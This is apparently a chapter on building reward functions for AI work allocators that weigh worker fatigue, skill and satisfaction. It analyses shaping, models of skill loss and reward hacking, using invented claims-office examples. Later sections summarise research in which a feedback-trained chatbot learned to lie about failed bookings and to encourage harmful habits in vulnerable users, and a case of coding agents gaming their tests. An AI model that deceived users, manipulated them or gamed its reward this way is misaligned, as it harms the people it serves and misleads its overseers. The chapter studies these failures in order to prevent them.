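Designers often use fatigue as an early sign of later harm, and they can penalize it in several ways. A level penalty depends on how tired the worker is after each decision. A change penalty subtracts reward when fatigue rises and restores it when fatigue falls. A peak penalty depends on the highest fatigue reached, or applies whenever fatigue passes a threshold. *Synergy Over Spiral* (2025), which models a picker and a robot in a warehouse, gives the robot a large fixed penalty if the picker's fatigue exceeds an ergonomic limit.

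Suppose breaks reduce fatigue. In one short shift, a worker's fatigue rises from 0 to 0.9, then falls to 0.2 after a break. In another, it rises from 0 to 0.2 and stays there.

| Penalty, without discounting | 0 → 0.9 → 0.2 | 0 → 0.2 → 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 |
| Change | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 | 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 |
| Peak | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The change penalty can't tell the two shifts apart. If F₀ is fatigue at the start and Fₙ is fatigue at the end, the changes add up to:

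(F₁ − F₀) + (F₂ − F₁) + … + (Fₙ − Fₙ₋₁) = Fₙ − F₀

Every value between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so these values cancel, leaving only the fatigue at the end of the shift minus the fatigue at the start.

This cancelling is useful for time. The gearbox factory's reward penalizes increases in the expected makespan and credits decreases, and the net total is the final makespan, the quantity that matters for production. Strain is different, because a worker who spent an hour at 0.9 still went through that hour, even if she feels fine by five o'clock. Penalizing increases without crediting decreases would distinguish the two shifts, with total penalties of 0.9 and 0.2, but would give the allocator no credit for letting anyone rest.

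Penalizing the level of fatigue can also rank schedules differently from penalizing its peak. Under a level penalty, which adds up fatigue across steps, six steps at 0.7 receive a penalty of 4.2 and one step at 0.9 receives 0.9. Under a peak penalty, the single step at 0.9 is worse. A level penalty suits harm that grows with time spent tired, while a peak penalty suits harm from brief overload. A level penalty should multiply fatigue by the minutes it lasts, or an allocator that makes more decisions per hour will receive a larger penalty for the same period of fatigue.

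### Why a change penalty may do nothing at all

The cancelling sum is the basis of a well-known result about reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to help a learner find a good policy sooner. Shaping can go wrong, as in an experiment recounted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016). A simulated cyclist earned rewards for riding towards a goal and lost nothing for riding away from it, so it learned to ride in circles near the start.

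Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives every state a number Φ (phi), called its potential, and adds this to each reward:

extra reward = γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(present state)

Over a whole run, the extra rewards cancel as the changes in fatigue do, leaving only the discounted potential of the last state minus the potential of the first. The learner's actions don't affect the first state. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the usual convention of setting the potential of every final state to zero. Every policy then earns the same total from the extra rewards, so they can't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the problem, any other kind of added reward may change the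 best policy.

This guarantee reassures a designer who wants faster learning, but it should worry one who wants to protect workers. An undiscounted penalty on changes in fatigue, with weight w, is potential-based shaping with Φ = −w · fatigue, except in how it treats the fatigue left at the end of the shift. The penalty affects the best policy only through that final fatigue. If the designer follows the convention of setting the final potential to zero, this effect disappears, and raising w from 1 to 1,000 does not change the best policy.

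The same thing can happen by accident. Suppose the claims office runs its allocator continuously, and the program records the overnight reset as a fall in fatigue from 1.20 to 0. The allocator loses 1.20w of reward during the day and gains 1.20w at night for recovery it didn't cause.

With discounting, a little of the penalty remains, because it comes before the reward that offsets it. A penalty of weight w on each change equals the neutral shaping term plus a penalty of weight (1 − γ) · w on the level. At γ = 0.9, a change penalty therefore works like a level penalty a tenth as large, and at γ = 0.99, like one a hundredth as large.

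Shaping can still help with a delayed harm that the reward already includes. Klassen suggests choosing a potential close to the best return achievable from each state. If the office penalises injuries, a potential that falls as strain accumulates gives the learner a signal of the danger long before anyone is hurt. But shaping leaves the original objective unchanged, so a harm whose weight discounting has reduced to 0.0003 keeps that weight.

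### Training tasks in a six-state model

A delayed benefit raises the same problem as a delayed harm. Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, describe a worker who has either low or high skill and faces one task at a time. Training tasks are good practice, routine tasks teach little, and novel tasks are ones that AI can't solve but a skilled person can. Two skill levels and three task types make six states. In each state, either the worker does the task or AI does:

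| Skill and task | Reward, worker | Reward, AI | Chance of high skill next, worker | Chance of high skill next, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, training | 10 | 15 | 30% | 0% |
| Low, routine | 9 | 14 | 5% | 0% |
| Low, novel | 0 | 1 | 20% | 0% |
| High, training | 11 | 16 | 99% | 95% |
| High, routine | 9.5 | 14.5 | 97% | 90% |
| High, novel | 100 | 1 | 99.9% | 96% |

Assigning the task to AI earns more in every row except the last, so an allocator that considered only immediate reward would give the worker only novel tasks, and only if the worker were highly skilled. A worker who started with low skill would get no practice and so would never become skilled enough to be given work.

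With a discount factor of 0.9, Yang and colleagues find that the low-skilled worker should do the training tasks and AI the routine ones. To see roughly why, suppose 40% of tasks are training tasks, 40% are routine and 20% are novel. Being skilled is then worth about 76 points in discounted future rewards, mostly because of the 100 points for novel tasks. Giving the worker a training or routine task lowers the immediate reward by 5 points. A training task adds a 30% chance of becoming skilled, worth 0.9 × 0.30 × 76 = 20.5 points, but a routine task adds only a 5% chance, worth 0.9 × 0.05 × 76 = 3.4 points.

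Yang and colleagues say the values are illustrative. Some of the conclusions are sensitive to them. If the three types of task are equally common, being skilled is worth about 123 points, and the low-skilled worker should do the routine tasks as well.

The discount factor of 0.9 is also enough only because workers in the model learn so quickly. If every chance of moving from low to high skill were a thirtieth as large, a training task would raise a worker's skill only 1% of the time. That chance would be worth 1.3 points at γ = 0.9, and AI would get the task. Raising γ to 0.99 would make it worth 5.9 points, enough for the worker to get the task again.

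If skilled workers earn a reward of 0 on novel tasks, as unskilled workers do, being skilled is worth less than 4 points, and AI gets every task. A novice then stays a novice, and a skilled worker loses her skill after about 15 tasks on average. A reward far below 100 for skilled novel work is enough to prevent this. With the 40:40:20 mix, the worker gets the training tasks as long as that reward is above about 15.

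A second model in the same paper applies this reasoning to resignations and retirement. Senior workers using AI earn their firm 30 points per period, and juniors add nothing while the seniors are there. Juniors cost 3 points per period and hiring costs 2, but a firm without juniors should still hire them, because seniors have a 7% chance of leaving each period and can't be replaced from the job market. The juniors should also work without AI, since that raises their chance of becoming ready for promotion from 30% to 35% per period.

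People who choose helpers task by task tend not to invest in novices. Beane, who studies work with intelligent machines, said in a talk covered by MIT Sloan that if experts had to choose when to include a novice they didn't need, "the practical answer is likely never."

### Models of skill loss and the manager's horizon

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, treat skill as a quantity that changes continuously. If a worker uses AI for a share u of the work, her skill S follows:

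rate of change of S = κ · (M · (1 − u) − S)

M is her maximum potential, and κ (kappa) sets how fast she learns and forgets. Skill settles where the bracket is zero, so someone who uses AI for half of the work ends up at half of her potential. Output is:

(1 − u) · S + (α + β · S − g · u) · u

Here α is what AI adds regardless of who uses it, β is what it adds per unit of the user's skill, and g makes each additional unit of AI use less productive than the last.

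Caosun and Aral compare the levels of AI use, u, that a manager and a worker would choose when α = 0.8, β = 1.3, κ = 0.3 and M = 1. The manager, who expects to stay three years, discounts the future at a rate of 0.33 a year and chooses 26% AI use. The worker, who plans a ten-year career, discounts it at 0.10 a year and chooses 14%. Her skill ends at 0.75 under the manager's policy and 0.86 under her own.

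With g = 1, the manager's policy immediately raises a fully skilled worker's output from 1 to 1.24. As skill fades, output falls. It drops below 1 after a little under five years, almost two years after the manager has left, and eventually settles at 0.94. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), which builds on this model, uses the manager's rate as the standard case and the worker's as a check.

Ordinary reinforcement-learning settings discount the future far more steeply than Caosun and Aral's short-sighted manager does. In the claims office, a γ of 0.99 per decision corresponds to a discount rate of about 80 a year. To match the manager's rate, the allocator would need a γ of about 0.99996.

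*Skill Atrophy and AI Productivity Measurement* (Bondi and Johnson, 2026) also models how delegating work to AI changes skill over time. According to Yang and colleagues, Bondi and Johnson are mainly concerned that standard estimates can overstate the long-run benefit of AI because they don't fully account for changes in skill. Caosun and Aral are more concerned with who decides. Both concerns apply to the example above, since a company that measured output only in the first month would report a gain of over 20% and miss the later loss.

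Yang and colleagues' model differs from both of these models by allowing for chance in which tasks arrive and whether practice succeeds. Yang and colleagues say the difference is that the choice of action in the other two depends essentially on time alone. That is inaccurate for Caosun and Aral's model, where the best level of AI use depends on the worker's current skill.

The models also differ on who should get the practice. When AI helps novices much more than experts, Caosun and Aral find that a team can split permanently. In one example with a maximum skill of 5, workers who start below 1.67 rely on AI until their skill reaches zero, while those who start above it reach their full potential. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) considers a firm that needs people to take over when AI fails. Among workers who are less productive than AI, the firm gives the least skilled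 the most practice because they have the most to learn. If workers can change employers, the firm may instead favour the most skilled of this group, since they care more about jobs that build valuable skills. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) finds that more AI assistance lowers long-run skill across the workforce and can lower productivity too, though not if skill hardly decays.

### Measured losses of skill

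The clearest measurement of experienced people losing a skill comes from a 2025 study of endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera (Budzyń and colleagues, cited by Singh and colleagues). After AI assistance became routine, the share of unassisted examinations in which they found an adenoma, a type of growth, fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%. Because the study compared results before and after, it can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients.

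Other studies measure skills that people failed to gain. Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) studied programmers learning a new software library. According to Singh and colleagues' summary, those who relied on AI gained little speed on average and were worse at reading and debugging code unaided. Caosun and Aral add that participants who delegated the coding learned least, while those who stayed mentally engaged learned more, but still less than the group without AI. In a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues, high school students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more practice problems than classmates who never had the tutor, but scored lower than those classmates after it was taken away.

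As evidence on the other side, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' skills, and leaves open whether generative AI will be different. The comparison may not hold, because a calculator only does the arithmetic, while a language model can also set up the problem. None of these studies tested an allocator that decides who gets which task. They support the idea that practice matters, but they don't provide the 30% and 5% values required by a model like Yang and colleagues'.

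Assigning a training task to a person also doesn't guarantee practice, because she may pass it to an AI tool. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can be rational even when she is more accurate than the AI, since solving the task takes effort and accepting an answer doesn't. In the paper's model, a bonus for correct independent work removes the bias towards accepting the AI's answer if it equals the amount that would compensate her for the effort, divided by her chance of being right. For a claims handler who is right 95% of the time and would need £1.90 to compensate for the effort, the bonus is £2. In an experiment with 180 people classifying distorted images, a bonus limited to images on which the AI was unsure reduced overreliance and improved results.

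### Should skill count for its own sake?

All the training in Yang and colleagues' main example depends on skill raising future output. Once skilled people no longer produce more on novel tasks, the planner lets the skill decline. Skill counts only through its effect on output, so the planner doesn't account for losses that fall on the worker but not on her employer.

Caosun and Aral close part of the gap by adding ω · S to the worker's payoff, where ω (omega) is the value of skill to her beyond her output for this firm, such as for side projects, understanding things independently and getting another job. In their example, if the manager's objective included an ω of about 0.6, AI use would settle at the 14% that the worker would choose. Yang and colleagues' model can include a similar term. When novel tasks no longer earn extra reward, a bonus of 3 points per task while the worker is skilled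 would be enough to return training tasks to the novice.

Some of what ω covers has instrumental value to someone other than the employer. If a handler's experience with fraud cases would earn her £5,000 a year more at another insurer, that money matters to her even though her present employer has no reason to count it. The case for including it is strong because the allocator's decisions can take it away from her. An employer could estimate it from wages and discount it at the worker's rate instead of the manager's.

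Counting skill as good in itself is harder to defend as a general rule. Suppose AI handles flood claims better than any person ever will, no employer will pay for the skill again, and the handler would rather learn something else. Her old skill may still be worth keeping on an objective-list theory, but a reward that kept her practising would delay customers' claims and waste her time for a benefit she doesn't want. If she does care about the craft, practising would also be good for her on a desire theory, and the office could let her reserve some hard cases for herself without requiring her colleagues to do the same.

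## How an allocator can raise a well-being score without helping anyone

When a reward includes a fatigue score, a survey rating or a bonus for skill, training pushes the allocator to improve that number. It may do this by making the work better for people, but it may also find assignments that improve the number without helping them. Researchers call the second outcome reward hacking, and it requires no intent to cheat. The learning rule in the claims office, for example, makes an assignment more likely whenever an above-average reward follows it, whatever the reason for the reward.

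A well-being term can fail because it measures the wrong thing, because it omits part of what matters, or because the allocator's choices change the measurement itself. The claims-office cases that follow are invented.

### Missing answers that count as "fine"

Suppose Ana and Ben share the office's 12 hard cases a day, and the reward includes their average satisfaction, which a weekly survey measures on a scale from 0 to 10. Each person's satisfaction would be 7 with no hard cases, and it falls by 0.25 for each hard case they handle a day. Ben never answers the survey, and the program records every missing answer as a 7, meaning "fine".

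| Hard cases for Ana and Ben | Recorded for Ana | Recorded for Ben | Recorded average | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 0 | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 6 and 6 | 5.5 | 7 | 6.25 | 5.5 |
| 0 and 12 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 |

The true average is the same for every split, but the recorded average is highest when Ben gets all the cases. The allocator only has to learn that hard cases don't lower the score when Ben does them. Dropping Ben from the average wouldn't help, because the score would then be Ana's rating alone, which is also highest when Ben does all the work. The problem can also get worse over time if the people with the heaviest load have the least time for surveys. In the Gap experiment, more than half of the eligible workers didn't answer.

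Even complete answers may measure the wrong thing. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that most existing measures of well-being rely on correlates, things that tend to accompany well-being. One example is the precision score in Duckworth and colleagues' system for financial analysts, which treats work as more rewarding when past operations suggest its flagged errors are more likely to be real.

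That is plausible for the tasks analysts have had so far. But the errors most certain to be real may also be the most obvious, such as a misplaced decimal point in a price, and an analyst who got only those would have a dull job despite an excellent score. The score is also an average, so if an analyst had two tasks rated 0.9 and 0.5, removing the less certain one would raise the score from 0.7 to 0.9 without making the remaining task any more interesting.

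A related mistake is to reward a step towards well-being as though it were well-being. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even slightly confusing means with ends can lead to poor results. In its example, an agent can reach a goal worth M points, but it then spends a very long time in an ordinary state. If the reward gives just M/20 for being at an intermediate step, the best policy is to stay there and never reach the goal. Similarly, a bonus for each hour of training, instead of for skill, could lead an allocator to keep people in training long after they have stopped learning.

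Using several measures helps if they fail in different circumstances. Ben's fatigue score would be 1.20 on a day with 12 hard cases, whether or not he answered the survey. A second questionnaire would add nothing, because he wouldn't answer that either. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) make the same point about groups of learned reward models, which reduce hacking but don't eliminate it, because the models share systematic errors.

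### A rested worker with no income

Suppose the office pays a handler £5 for each hard case and sets the weight on fatigue at 1. At that weight the allocator gives her no cases. Her fatigue is zero every evening, the best result the fatigue term can record, but she earns £60 a day less than she would with all 12 cases. The term measures her fatigue correctly but omits her income. A minimum number of cases would solve this, but someone would first have to notice the omission.

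In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell work out when an omission has to end badly. Their model world has several attributes that people value. A designer writes a proxy that covers only some of them, and a machine keeps changing the world to raise the proxy. The theorem needs these premises:

| Premise | Does it hold at work? |
|---|---|
| The proxy covers fewer attributes than people care about. | Almost always. A reward with output and fatigue still leaves out income, skill and control over one's work. |
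| More of any attribute is better, other things being equal. | Mostly, if the designer defines the attributes carefully. Less mental workload, for example, isn't always better. |
| The attributes compete for limited resources. | Yes, once the obvious waste is gone. The Gap stores had not reached that point. |
| The machine raises the proxy as far as it will go. | Partly. The claims office has only 12 hard cases to move, and people can step in. |
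| Going far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad overall. | Probably, because returns diminish. In the gearbox factory, the last savings in exertion took far more time than the first. |
| An omitted attribute can fall low enough to do serious damage. | It depends on the attribute. A contract can put a floor under pay, but hardly under boredom. |

Under these premises, the machine eventually pushes people's overall welfare below any given level, provided the omitted attributes can fall far enough. Suppose it has reached the state with the highest proxy score among all states where welfare is at or above that level. It can lower an omitted attribute a little more and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes. This increases the proxy score, so the machine makes the change. Welfare must now be below the chosen level, because the previous state had the highest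 proxy score of any state that met it.

Their example is a website with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Welfare is the sum of the four. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The best mix is therefore 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement raises each to about 7.1, which uses up all the resources and leaves the other two at zero. Its own score rises from 10 to 14.1, but total welfare falls from 20 to 14.1.

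A workplace rarely meets all the premises, so the theorem doesn't prove that an allocator with an incomplete reward will ruin its workers. Another result in the paper is easier to apply. If the process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. So if a contract guarantees a 20-minute break to prevent abuse and the reward omits breaks, the allocator will tend to give people exactly 20 minutes whenever a longer break would reduce output.

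Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to have the machine leave every attribute the proxy omits unchanged, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. An office could apply this by forbidding the allocator to change anyone's hours or pay, but the rule wouldn't protect attributes that nobody has listed. The second is to update the proxy regularly so that it covers whatever matters most at the moment. If a handler's income has fallen, for example, managers add income to the reward at the next review. This works in the model if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and if people know which attributes matter most. An allocator that reassigns work every minute is unlikely to meet these conditions if managers review its reward only once a year.

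Some researchers argue that a machine should also remain uncertain about its objective. The claims office's allocator could hold two candidate rewards, one based on fatigue alone and one based on both fatigue and pay. When the two favor different decisions about taking away a handler's last cases, the allocator could ask her or the manager. This would protect her income, but only because one of the candidates includes pay. If all the candidates omitted pay, they would not conflict over this decision, and the allocator would not ask anyone.

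### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict answer. They call a proxy and the true reward hackable if there are two policies, A and B, that the two rewards put in opposite order:

J_proxy(A) < J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) > J_true(B)

J is a policy's expected return. If no such pair of policies exists, a change of policy that raises the proxy can never lower the true reward.

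The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is safe, even though it ignores the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth 2 points to the owner. Roughly, a proxy can safely leave things out if together they matter no more than any single thing it includes. The fatigue term fails this test because it ranks a day without cases above a day with eight, while most people paid by the case would prefer the day with eight.

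Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy can assign cases with any probabilities, the only safe proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that rank them all equal. With a limited list of policies, a useful safe proxy always exists. An employer choosing among five tested schedules can therefore check the proxy's ranking pair by pair. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares only two policies, a reference policy and the one that is best under a repaired reward. It proves, under its own assumptions, that the repaired reward doesn't rank them in the wrong order.

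The strict definition also doesn't distinguish a sensible proxy from an absurd one. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts instead from a base policy, such as the way a manager assigns work now. A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and choices that arise under the base policy. Hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

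In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic on a motorway. Average speed is a good proxy for short journey times as long as everyone drives normally. When the cars learned to maximise it, they blocked the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flowed freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. The fatigue term could fail in the same way. Among the days a reasonable manager plans, the less tiring ones may well be better for the handler, but that is no evidence that a day with no work would be better too.

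The remedy is to raise the proxy while staying close to the base policy. If we measure both gains in standard deviations under the base policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the new policy's situations and choices differ from those of the base policy. Suppose the manager has given the handler half of every kind of hard case, and a new allocator gives her 80% of them. If the situations otherwise stay the same, χ² is 0.8²/0.5 + 0.2²/0.5 − 1 = 0.36. With r at 0.8, the square root in the formula is also 0.36. If the proxy rises by 0.5, the true reward rises by at least (0.5 − 0.36)/0.8 = 0.175. If the allocator gave her every hard case, χ² would be 1, and the same rise in the proxy would not guarantee any rise in the true reward. The formula also gives no guarantee for situations that never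 occur under the base policy, such as a handler's day without work.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in five settings. The table shows the true reward. Higher is better, and the units differ between rows.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy, staying close | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
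| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato-watering game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every time, optimising the proxy alone produced worse results than the base policy, while adding a penalty for departing from the base policy produced better results than it. But these results use the best of several penalty strengths, which would be harder for an employer to identify without observing the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, training with the penalty also achieved only about a ninth of the improvement that training on the true reward did.

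The insulin simulation also shows that small changes to single decisions can add up. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time looked much like the base policy, yet it led to blood sugar far outside the healthy range. One extra case a day might look harmless and still exhaust a handler over a month, so the office would need to compare the resulting fatigue as well as the assignments. If the present manager always gives the worst work to the same person, a policy that stays close to the manager's will continue to do so.

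### Useful terms that crowd out the main one

Recent experiments with language models show that a composite reward can fail even when each of its terms rewards something useful. Li and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with one point for a correct answer and one for an answer shorter than 200 tokens. An answer could earn both points, but a model with 4 billion parameters ended up giving bare answers of about nine tokens. It answered 22% of new problems correctly at least once in four attempts, compared with 63% for the same model trained on correctness alone.

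The easier reward term dominated training. In a simplified version of the problem, one behaviour is correct 91% of the time and brief 10% of the time, so it earns 1.01 points on average. Another is correct 10% of the time and always brief, so it earns 1.10. Li and colleagues prove that, in this setting, training on the sum of the two rewards leads to the brief behaviour even if the model initially favours the more accurate one.

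When Li and colleagues gave correctness a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, instead of weighting them equally, the same model still solved only 21%. This is partly because the training method compares several attempts at the same problem. It subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If none of eight attempts is correct and one is brief, the brief attempt scores 2.65 whether brevity has a weight of 0.1 or 0.001. On problems that the model can't yet solve, a tiny weight therefore has the same effect as a large one. The model also solved only 22% when training used the smaller of the two rewards or adjusted a Lagrange multiplier, though both formulas can help elsewhere.

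In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) used a reward that gave equal weight to accuracy, format and length. Within five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an agent with five reward terms. From about step 1,302, the agent's scores for good behaviour kept rising while its accuracy fell.

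An allocator could err by favoring either the well-being score or speed too heavily. In the claims office, the easiest way to get a perfect fatigue score is to give the worker no work. But if the well-being term is a monthly survey that responds slowly, and speed improves with every assignment, the allocator will tend to favor speed.

Yuan, Fan and colleagues' remedy raises the weights of terms that are lagging, unstable or no longer improving. On three sets of mathematics problems, it achieved an average accuracy of 60.7%, compared with 37.5% with fixed weights and 55.9% before training, but the scores for format and length were about 25 points lower than with fixed weights. That was a good trade-off for mathematics, where accuracy matters most. In an office, such a method would change the relative weights of mistakes and fatigue during training without anyone deciding to change them.

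Another remedy is a gate, which gives credit for the secondary term only if the main one succeeds. With a gate, Li and colleagues' model solved 58% of the problems, and its answers were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. *xRouter* (2025), a system that sends questions to different language models, uses the same idea:

reward = success × (K − λ · cost)

Success is 1 or 0, and K is a fixed bonus, so a cheap failure earns nothing. ToolOrchestra also gives failed attempts no reward.

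A gate is a poor way to account for human strain. If well-being counts only when the claim is settled correctly, a wrongly settled claim earns zero whether or not it exhausted the handler. Li and colleagues assume that one term is the main objective and leave cases with several main objectives, or none, to future work, but an employer that cares about workers for their own sake has at least two.

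### Satisfaction that rises when people quit

Suppose the claims office now has ten handlers. Two rate their satisfaction at 2 and eight at 7, so the average is 6. If the two unhappy handlers quit, the average rises to 7, although nobody's satisfaction has changed. An allocator that maximised this average could learn to give unhappy people the work most likely to make them quit. The office can prevent this by continuing to include leavers' last ratings in the average, though that also penalises the allocator when someone leaves for a dream job.

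Assignments can also change what people ask for. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models this for a system that recommends content. If θ is a user's lasting preference and x₁, x₂ and so on are the items shown so far, the preference that the user expresses after t rounds is:

(αθ + x₁ + x₂ + … + xₜ) / (α + t)

The parameter α sets how firmly the person holds the lasting preference. Suppose Ana's lasting preference is for eight hard cases a day, α is 10, and the allocator gives her two a day for 30 days. She will then ask for (10 × 8 + 30 × 2)/40 = 3.5 a day. The gap between what she gets and what she asks for has shrunk from 6 to 1.5, so a score based on her requests improves even though her work hasn't changed. The paper presents its model as an illustration, not as evidence that people behave this way.

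Experiments show that a learner can discover whose feedback is easiest to influence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that had already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In different tests, it gave therapy-like support, booked tickets, advised people who were considering something harmful, and answered political questions. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage drug use if the user wanted approval for it, and to say that a failed booking had succeeded.

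In a further test of the therapy-like chats, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not change. In an office of 50 people, 2% is one person, and the average satisfaction score could be high even if that person got all the worst work.

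Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some cases, but in the booking test the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling instead. When the researchers had the chatbot write out its reasoning, it usually justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. An allocator's explanation of its assignments is therefore not proof that they are good for people.

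These users were simulated, and the researchers built the weakness into some of them, so the experiment shows what training can find but not how many real people are vulnerable. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) cites some evidence from real users, a 2025 study in which Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict positive reactions in a product's live traffic. They reported a gain, but also pressure towards reward hacking that they had to balance against helpfulness and safety.

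In theory, hiding people's traits from the learner would remove the targeting, because a learner that can't tell types of people apart optimises for the average across them. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reproduces the targeting when the traits are visible and contrasts it with training in which the users' goals are hidden. Hiding traits would not remove the incentive to please people in harmful ways, and it would seriously handicap an allocator, which needs to know who is tired to protect them.

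### Measures that stay out of training

An employer can detect some of these failures with a held-out measure, which is never used in the reward. *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026) shows why this is useful. Its reward favoured new, stable crystals, and in one version the learner exploited it by proposing structures made of a single chemical element, which made up 53.5% of the apparent successes. A guard fixed this, but the reward and the benchmark still shared components, so a better benchmark score could partly reflect the reward's flaws. The paper therefore also used a quantum-mechanical calculation, the only check that no reward had used.

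For an allocator, held-out measures could include sick leave, resignations and confidential interviews. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) proposes asking willing users how they are doing days or weeks later. It suggests using the answers only for evaluation at first, and for training once researchers have validated them. Once used for training, the answers would no longer be an independent check. Sick-leave figures also gradually lose their independence if a designer keeps adjusting the reward until they look good. People have already lived with a problem by the time held-out measures show it, so an office still needs limits on how far the allocator can change their work.

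### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook is a well-documented case outside work. According to Metz of CNN Business, users had begun liking, commenting on and resharing posts less in late 2017. Early in 2018, Facebook began to rank posts by a new score for "meaningful social interactions". The score gave different numbers of points to likes, comments and replies to event invitations, and also depended on the relationship between the people involved.

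Facebook said that the change would encourage people to interact more with friends and family. But people comment in arguments as well as in friendly chats. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported, from internal documents, that BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, had complained to Facebook that a post that had people arguing about race did well, while articles on self-care and animals had trouble finding readers. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for its audience, so it had an interest in complaining.

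Facebook's own staff had similar concerns and warned that the change was making the platform angrier, according to the Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021). Company researchers found that publishers and political parties had shifted their posts towards outrage and sensationalism, which brought in comments and reactions. The score measured the wrong thing and also changed what people posted.

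Facebook defended the change and blamed partisan divisions on history, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. That is a fair reply to the claim that a ranking formula created those divisions, but it doesn't answer the narrower criticism, based on the company's own research, that the score rewarded angry posts.

### Has a work allocator done this?

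No published study seems to document a deployed work allocator raising a well-being score without helping the workers. The nearest evidence is about AI workers. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that several AI orchestrators gave more tasks to a coding agent that had learned to game its automated tests than to a version of the same agent that had not.

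The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that the problem is rare. Most learned allocators have no well-being term to game, and most of those with one have run only in simulations, where a program generates the workers' fatigue or preferences. A missing survey answer or a lost income can't appear in such a simulation unless somebody has programmed it in. To find a real case, researchers would need an employer's records of assignments, well-being scores, sick leave and resignations. They would have to examine these records person by person, because an average could hide the one handler in 50 who gets all the worst work.

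## How workers and managers respond to the measure

Workers and managers can also change a well-being score without changing how the work affects people. Suppose a claims handler tells the office each afternoon whether she is tired or rested. If nobody acts on her answer, she has little reason to give a false one. Once answering "tired" gets her lighter work, her answer also depends on whether she wants it.

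Suppose a worker is tired on 30% of afternoons and always says so. If she also says she is tired on half of the afternoons when she is rested, she reports tiredness on 65% of afternoons, and only 46% of those reports are true. An allocator trained on her honest answers would then take hard cases away from her on many afternoons when she is rested. If the office responds by ignoring such reports, she gets no relief when she really is tired, and neither does a colleague who never exaggerated.

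A handler who is paid by the case has an incentive to hide that she is tired, because admitting it lowers her income. In Yu and colleagues' scheduling program for online workers, a worker could falsely report a low mood to get rest or a high one to get more work. Sensor readings are harder to fake, though a worker can still raise her heart rate on purpose.

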